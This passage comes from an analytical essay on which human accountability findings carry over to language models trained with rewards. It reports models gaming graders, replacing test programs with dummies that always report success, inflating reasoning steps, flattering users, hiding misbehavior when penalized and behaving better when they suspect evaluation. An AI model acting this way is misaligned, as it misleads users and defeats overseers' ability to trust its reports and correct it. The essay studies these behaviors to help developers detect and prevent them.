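The spread of misconduct looks a little like the crowding out of human motives, since in both cases a reward may weaken a restraint that it wasn't meant to affect. But in crowding-out theory, payment itself does the harm, even when it is for good work, so people paid for honesty might come to value it less. In models, the trouble seems to start when training rewards them for gaming. Llama did not get worse when it was rewarded on the repaired problems, and Jagadeesh and colleagues made a model more honest by rewarding honesty.

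A closer human comparison might be someone who pads one report, starts to think of themselves as a cheat, and then cheats at other things. An excuse such as "everyone knows this is just an exercise" could protect that person's self-image, much as inoculation seems to protect a model's character.

The comparison fails when the exercise ends. An employee knows that permission to pad a practice report doesn't apply to real ones, and a later instruction not to pad would only make this clearer. But some of the inoculated models returned to their old behavior when they received that kind of instruction.

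### Stopping, replaying and repairing

Developers can save a copy of a model before training, stop training when gaming appears, and go back to the saved version. An employer can move a forecaster to another job before the forecaster learns all the loopholes, but can't make them forget the ones they already know.

Stopping early is indiscriminate, because it also ends real improvement. Byrnes thinks the simplest version, freezing a system's desires after a set time, is too crude. Blocking only certain changes in certain situations, as the brain may do with compassion, would be better, but it could also lock in bad desires that the system acquired early.

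It is also hard to know when to stop training, because gaming can decline and then return, as it did when Wu and Tang's models rewrote their tests. Golechha and colleagues saw a model learn to game, lose nearly all its reward, and then learn to game again more reliably.

A developer can find rare misconduct in a model by replaying a situation many times. Suppose a model misrepresents a source on one page in 200. A human forecaster who did so at the same rate and wrote 100 pages a year would do it about once every two years. A developer can collect 1,000 pages from the model in an afternoon, with a better than 99% chance that at least one contains a misrepresentation. The developer can also change one sentence in the prompt and try again, and the model won't remember the first attempt as a person would.

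But thousands of replays won't help if none includes the cue that triggers the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture that was 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, the rate was 25%. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In a small experiment by Golechha and colleagues, telling a model it was being evaluated reduced misconduct more than telling it to act ethically.

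The third advantage is that when developers find a trick, they can fix the grader and retrain the model from a version that never learned the trick. This can work very well, as Jose and Stastny's repaired problems showed.

The objection is that developers can repair only the flaws they notice. Suppose a forecasting model can raise its score by inventing sources, adding irrelevant statistics or subtly misrepresenting real studies. Inventing sources raises the score most, so the model learns to do that first. The developers notice and fix the grader, then do the same for irrelevant statistics. That leaves misrepresenting studies, and the developers don't know the subject well enough to recognize it. In their audits, they see less gaming after each repair, even as the model misrepresents studies more often.

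Wang and colleagues describe a similar process in which models and graders adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of coding tasks so that no single cheat would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. The models replaced the basic programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success.

Penalizing the gaming that developers can see may also teach a model to hide it. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their reasoning. Under enough pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping it. Character training might also make cheating harder to detect. On one set of difficult coding tasks, all three AI monitors that Khursheed and colleagues tried caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. This was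 apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

Retraining from a clean copy avoids some of this, because the new model hasn't been trained against the old audit. But developers still choose which model to keep. Suppose they train 20 versions that all game, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the audit. There is an 88% chance that at least one will pass and be released.

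Developers can reduce this risk by reserving one check, such as forecast accuracy, and never using it for training, repairs or choosing between versions. Misrepresented studies might still go unnoticed, and if the developers adjusted the grader until the results of this check also looked good, they would need a new check.

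## Which human findings survive the difference?

Developers can't repeat every accountability experiment each time they train a model, so they need a way to guess which human findings will hold. They have no established method for this, but asking why each finding occurred in people is a reasonable start.

Some findings depended on what the score measured and what it missed. The Heinz managers' bonus depended on reported earnings, which they could raise by selling more food or just by changing when they shipped it. Training a model to raise reported earnings would reward the same change in timing, so we should expect findings like this to carry over to trained models.

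Other findings depended on traits of the human mind, such as fear of embarrassment or difficulty weighing many facts at once. A model may behave the same way, especially after learning from so much human writing, but the human result is only weak evidence that it will, so researchers need new evidence from models.

The remaining findings arise because people know little about the judge. A model in training learns a little about what the grader rewards from every score, so these effects should fade as training goes on.

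Imagining two changes to an experiment helps separate these explanations. If the effect would disappear once people saw the judge's scoring sheet, it depended on their not knowing how they were scored. If it would disappear in people with perfect memories who never felt embarrassed, it depended on psychology. An effect that would survive both changes probably comes from the score itself.

The table applies this test to five findings. Some have more than one cause, so it lists the main one.

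| Finding in people | Mainly depends on | What to expect from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| They drift toward the views of a known audience | What the score measures | The same, wherever agreement raises the reward |
| They think more self-critically when they don't know the audience's views | Not knowing the judge | The effect fades as training reveals the judge |
| Process accountability helps on simple tasks but not on configural ones, where features interact | The human mind | Unknown |
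| Outcome accountability makes judgments noisier | The human mind | Unknown, possibly the reverse |
| Process accountability reduces selfish choices by making people feel less powerful | The human mind | Unknown, though a similar result could have another cause |

### Agreeing with the audience

People agree with an audience partly because they want its approval. But the drift toward agreement can happen without that human motive, because it only requires a judge who gives higher marks for agreement than for correction.

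Many graders do this, at least some of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied graders trained on people's choices between responses, the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's mistake. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements earned more reward on average.

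The researchers then let a grader choose the best response from a growing number of candidates. Having more candidates increased sycophancy on questions where the grader favored endorsement and reduced it on the others.

But the average reward can be a poor guide to what happens under strong optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's responses correct the user and each scores 0.6. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of those score 0.5, while the remaining 5% are so flattering that they score 1. Agreement averages only 0.525, so the grading seems to favor correction.

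| Responses to choose from | Chance that the highest-scoring one agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 100 | 92% |

A developer who tried only four responses would conclude that this grader reduces sycophancy. With 100 responses, one of the rare flattering ones will probably appear and get the highest score.

It also matters who does the judging. Shapira and colleagues suspect that graders become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. They haven't tested this, but *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with a similar result in people. Raters who were accountable to the people they rated emphasized the positive and inflated their ratings, while raters who were accountable to a graduate student considered the whole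 performance and were more accurate.

Reward isn't the only source of sycophancy in models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Even models that had gone through only pretraining leaned toward the answer in the claim, and they leaned further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this was priming, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim.

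Training after pretraining made models change their answers when a user objected. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models changed more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain of. The effect had already appeared when the models were trained to imitate example responses, before any preference training. In one family of models, preference training then reduced it.

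Direct comparisons with people are rare. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models protected the self-image of people asking for advice 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did. That fits the idea that training puts more pressure on models to please than ordinary social life puts on people. But the human advisers may have had little reason to please the person asking, so the comparison doesn't show how people and models differ under equal pressure.

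The known audience can also be the grader instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study summary, gives an example from a model late in its RL training. When the user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

### When the judge is unknown

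People tend to think more carefully when they don't know what an audience wants. But Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability could make judgment worse in an organization with well-known standards, because employees may follow an accepted procedure even when it is defective.

A developer can keep the scoring sheet out of a model's prompt, but the scores still carry information about the sheet. A judge that keeps changing is the closest substitute for one that stays unknown. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another model checking each response against a rubric (a list of criteria). At every training step, the researchers ignored a random selection of the criteria, about 30% in some runs and 50% in others. They measured quality with a stronger judge not used in training.

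In the largest model's scientific runs, quality peaked after about 200 steps and then fell, even as the training score stayed high. Quality fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric, 18.0 points when ignoring 30% of the criteria, and 16.4 points when ignoring 50%. Ignoring criteria took little effort and reduced the decline, but most of it remained.

A model can learn to exploit a rubric that changes at random because the rubric still has a stable average. Yang and colleagues prove that, before the algorithm standardizes the rewards, ignoring random criteria only multiplies the average push toward or away from each response by a common factor. Suppose every rubric includes "well organized", and the model has learned to satisfy it with neat but empty headings. If the grader ignores a random half of the criteria, those headings will still earn reward on about half of the prompts in every training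 step. A person who faces one unfamiliar panel can't learn what hundreds of panels prefer on average.

A criterion is even harder to hide when others in the rubric reward the same thing. If three criteria overlap in this way, and the grader ignores each with a 50% chance, it ignores all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and had the grader ignore the whole group, which improved quality further.

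Constantly changing the graders might also teach a model to work out what any panel wants, if varied training favors reward-seeking as it does in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that reasoned at great length about the purpose of its test environment, including what its makers would want it to think they wanted. Guessing at graders' motives in this way mostly helps a model get a better grade, whereas considering objections, as Tetlock's participants did, can improve the answer itself.

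People in these experiments had one audience, whereas a model has a user who reads its answer and a grader that shaped its habits during training. Hiding the user's opinion from the model is worthwhile because the model then can't echo it, but this doesn't remove habits that the grader has already rewarded.

### Rewards for reasoning steps

Process accountability helped people on the simple phone task but not on the one where features interacted. De Langhe and colleagues think this is because accountability improved how people weighed separate features, but not how they judged by resemblance to remembered cases.

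A neural network might not divide the work this way, so the result is weak evidence about models. A direct test would train copies of a model on both kinds of phone task, rewarding some copies for accurate predictions and others for their written reasoning. Existing research on models mostly compares rewarding steps with rewarding answers on problems such as mathematics, without separating tasks in which features add up from tasks in which they interact.

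That research does suggest that the value of checking steps depends on how hard the developer optimizes against the checker. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), graders that score each step are often better than graders that score whole solutions at choosing among finished solutions, which was the setting in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The advantage of scoring steps is less clear when the scores become the reward in RL. Outcome rewards can then work better, and step rewards may lead to severe gaming because step scores tend to be noisier.

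Models have found several ways to game these rewards. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports one called step inflation, where a model writes more and more steps to raise its score. For example, if the score is the percentage of steps that are correct, a four-step solution with one wrong step scores 75%. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises the score to 95% without fixing the mistake.

In other runs, the model attempted the problem, failed, and then added a different problem that already had a correct solution. The grader gave the whole response full marks. With two of the graders, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps.

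Rewarding each step can also lead a model to write too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one version of the training algorithm put responses with more steps at a disadvantage. The model learned to write a single very long step, which defeated the purpose of checking the reasoning step by step. The human equivalent would be a forecaster who is graded on each paragraph and learns either to add obvious paragraphs or to merge them all into one.

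These tricks exploit how the score adds up or divides the reasoning, so the general lesson from humans, that process accountability can be gamed, carries over. The model in *OPD Before RL* (2026) increasingly stated that its response satisfied the rubric, even when the response lacked the derivation the user had asked for. A forecaster who writes "I have carefully weighed both sides" is trying the same thing. The researchers responded with a grader that must quote supporting text before it gives credit. Penalizing bad reasoning that a grader can see may also teach a model to hide it.

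Checking the final answer as well can help. *Stop Summation* recommends combining rewards for reasoning steps with rewards for verifiably correct answers. But the balance between them matters. When the researchers doubled the rewards for reasoning steps, the model's training still collapsed after 365 training steps.

### Does judging outcomes add noise?

Outcome accountability sometimes makes people's judgments worse. Self and colleagues describe an experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo in which people watched 30 recorded job interviews and rated the candidates. The ratings agreed better with supervisors' later assessments of the candidates' performance when people expected to justify their procedure, and less well when they expected their ratings to be compared with experts' ratings.

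The less accurate ratings may have been noisier, or the raters may have concentrated on the wrong things. One explanation, which Patil and colleagues attribute to Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, is that judging people by outcomes puts them under too much stress to think well. If so, the finding depends on how people respond to stress, and we have no particular reason to expect it in a model.

Outcome rewards might make a model's answers less noisy. Suppose a model must say yes or no to questions where yes is right 60% of the time, and it can't tell the questions apart. Saying yes earns an average reward of 0.6 and saying no earns 0.4, so RL will push the model toward saying yes every time. Its answers become perfectly consistent but are right only 60% of the time, so someone who takes the consistency for confidence will trust them too much.

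Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining made a model's lead for its top answer over its second choice about 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of at least 89%, well above their accuracy.

We can't attribute this to outcome rewards alone, because these models also learned from examples and preferences. In two of the families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the last training stage was RL on problems with checkable answers. The lead grew during that stage in OLMo 2 but stayed the same in Tülu 3.

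Luck may instead add noise between training runs. Two runs with the same grader can settle on different habits, as some of Geodesic's simulations did, and each model will then repeat its own. Averaging answers from 100 people can cancel some of their individual errors, but averaging 100 answers from the same model will mostly preserve its error.

Outcome scores don't show how a result was achieved, and this limitation should carry over from people to models. A bank that judges traders only by profit has difficulty telling skill from luck. Similarly, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for the correct final answer doesn't distinguish an answer that the model derived from one that it guessed and then checked. Guessing and checking also earns more reward than giving up, and the paper conjectures that this is why models learn to do it. It doesn't test this explanation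 with a training experiment.

### Feeling less powerful

According to Self and colleagues, process accountability reduced selfish investments in Pitesa and Thau's experiments by making people feel they had less power to act. Having to explain the expected outcome made selfish choices more common.

Even among people, small details might change this effect. Patil and colleagues note that one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or make a curious question sound like an accusation. People may take such wording as a sign of how much the evaluator respects them.

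If a prompt tells a model that it has a lot of power or very little, the model may describe itself that way, but this wouldn't show that a feeling of power affects its choices. A model could still reproduce Pitesa and Thau's result for a different reason. Suppose an investment model gets more reward for risky trades, but a grader reads its explanations and marks down trades that endanger the client's money. Training will make those trades rarer whether or not the model has any sense of power.

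The difference would show in situations that the grader never covered. A person who feels less powerful might be more cautious about every use of the client's money, while a model that has only learned to avoid certain trades might still charge excessive fees. Researchers could test for something closer to the human effect by varying both the power described in the prompt and the need for the model to explain its decisions, then looking at choices that had never affected its reward. If process accountability works as it does in people, it should reduce selfish choices most when the prompt gives the model a lot of power.

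### Work that nobody measures

Economists have a well-known account of how a score can damage the work it leaves out. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one of them. In a simple version, the worker's payoff is

fixed wage + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here t₁ is effort on the measured task, t₂ is effort on the unmeasured one, α is the bonus per unit of measured effort, and C is the worker's cost of total effort. An hour on either task is equally tiring, but only the measured one earns a bonus, so any positive bonus makes the worker spend every hour on the measured task.

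Holmström and Milgrom assume that people don't mind a moderate amount of work, so a worker without a bonus still does some. The worker also has no reason to prefer one task over the other, and so might as well divide the time as the employer asks. If the employer needs both tasks, the best bonus may be zero. For example, paying teachers for test scores could lead them to spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the tasks compete less directly for the worker's effort, a small bonus may be better than none.

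This result should carry over to models to some extent, because it depends on what the score leaves out and on effort being limited. A model doesn't get tired, but its responses have limited space, and training can improve only so many things at once.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a close parallel. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader scoring answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, they measured how often three stronger judges all rejected the credit a model had just started to receive for a criterion. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

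But a better grader couldn't make up for what the rubric omitted. Judges preferred the responses from after training when they used the rubric, but preferred those from before training when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. Their evidence is correlational, but the explanation makes sense. Suppose each claim in a response has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A response with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, while one with 30 claims has only a 21% chance. The longer response may satisfy more criteria, and it loses no points for its extra errors unless the rubric penalizes them.

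### What weak responders don't reveal

A finding can hold in models and still be badly wrong about the size of the effect. To see how, suppose someone can put honest effort h and gaming effort g into a task. The supervisor pays a reward for both, though less for gaming:

reward = h + 0.2g

Effort has a cost:

cost = (c/2)(h² + g²)

The number c sets how expensive effort is. A person in a short experiment has a high c, because each improvement takes time and thought. Training corresponds to a low c, because an algorithm can try many variations cheaply. There is also only so much honest work to do, so h can't exceed 1. The supervisor actually cares about

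true value = h − g

Someone who maximizes reward minus cost will add honest effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, at h = 1/c, or until h reaches its limit of 1, whichever comes first. Gaming has no upper limit, and they will add it until g = 0.2/c.

| Cost of effort (c) | Honest effort (h) | Gaming (g) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
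| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.40 | −1 |

A supervisor who has studied only people with c between 1 and 2 would see that stronger responses to the reward bring more true value, and that gaming is always one fifth of honest effort. The supervisor would reasonably conclude that incentives help and that gaming is a minor problem. True value over this range is exactly 0.8/c. Extending that trend to c = 0.1 predicts a true value of 8, but the actual value is −1.

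The supervisor was right about the people. The trend reverses because honest effort reaches its limit and gaming doesn't, and nobody with c above 1 gets far enough for the reversal to appear. If honest work had no limit, the value really would be 8. This mechanism differs from Holmström and Milgrom's because gaming here never takes effort away from honest work.

A conscience would make the human results even more misleading. Suppose that guilt also subtracts 0.3 from a person's payoff for each unit of gaming. Gaming adds only 0.2, so nobody does it, and the supervisor doesn't discover the flaw. If the reward doubled, gaming would add 0.4 and become worthwhile.

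If a few people in the human study game the score, the supervisor still learns that the score has a flaw and what the flaw looks like. To predict what training will do, the supervisor would also need to know how much honest work there is to do and how easily a model can game the score. The supervisor may be able to estimate the amount of honest work. In the central-bank example, they could ask experts at what point further analysis of the March evidence stops improving their forecasts.

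### Is human gaming a lower bound?

People sometimes game more than models do, so the human rate of gaming isn't a reliable minimum for models, even if human experiments tend to understate gaming. One might expect models to game at least as much as people, because they have read about most human tricks and training pushes them harder toward a high score.

Strong optimization can remove a trick as effectively as it can spread one. Suppose a model pads 10% of its forecasts before training, and a grader that reliably detects padding subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each padded forecast. With the KL penalty from earlier and β at 0.01, the best policy pads fewer than 0.1% of forecasts. People change less in response to a small penalty, and many would probably still pad occasionally.

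Some models also game very little. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks never cheated, while some people lied about their die rolls and some Chicago teachers cheated on their pupils' tests. So the rate at which people cheat in one setting can't serve as a minimum for every model in another. The tasks were too different to show that Claude is more honest than people.

People also have opportunities to game incentives that a model may lack. In the 1940s the sociologist Donald Roy worked in a machine shop that paid by the piece. His colleagues often produced much less than they could, because they expected managers to cut the rate if they earned too much. They were gaming future rates as well as their current pay. A model that trains on separate tasks, with a fixed reward for each, gains nothing by holding back in this way. It also can't agree with others to work slowly unless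 its training involves other agents.

A model may also miss a loophole that people would spot immediately. Someone who reads the scoring rule can work out a loophole before doing any work, but RL can reinforce one only after the model has tried it. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave a model three extra points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever the lines contained. Adding empty lines would have been easy, yet the trained model wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines than its wrong ones and a higher share of lines with arithmetic.

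That case is weaker than it looks because most solutions needed more than three lines anyway. Padding would rarely have gained anything, so a person probably wouldn't have padded them either.

The human rate of gaming is a more sensible minimum for a model when the model is judged by the same flawed score, has the same opportunities to exploit it, and can score higher by gaming than by honest work. Training must also last long enough for the model to find the exploit, and nothing else in its training should discourage gaming.

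Assuming a minimum without checking these conditions can lead developers to mistake honest forecasts for gaming. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of forecasts that game the score and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If models game 10% of the time, as people did in a hypothetical earlier study, two thirds of the flagged forecasts are gaming. If the true rate for models is one in a thousand, the monitor flags about 500 honest forecasts for every 9 that game the score. A developer who trusted the human figure would treat most of those 500 as cheating.
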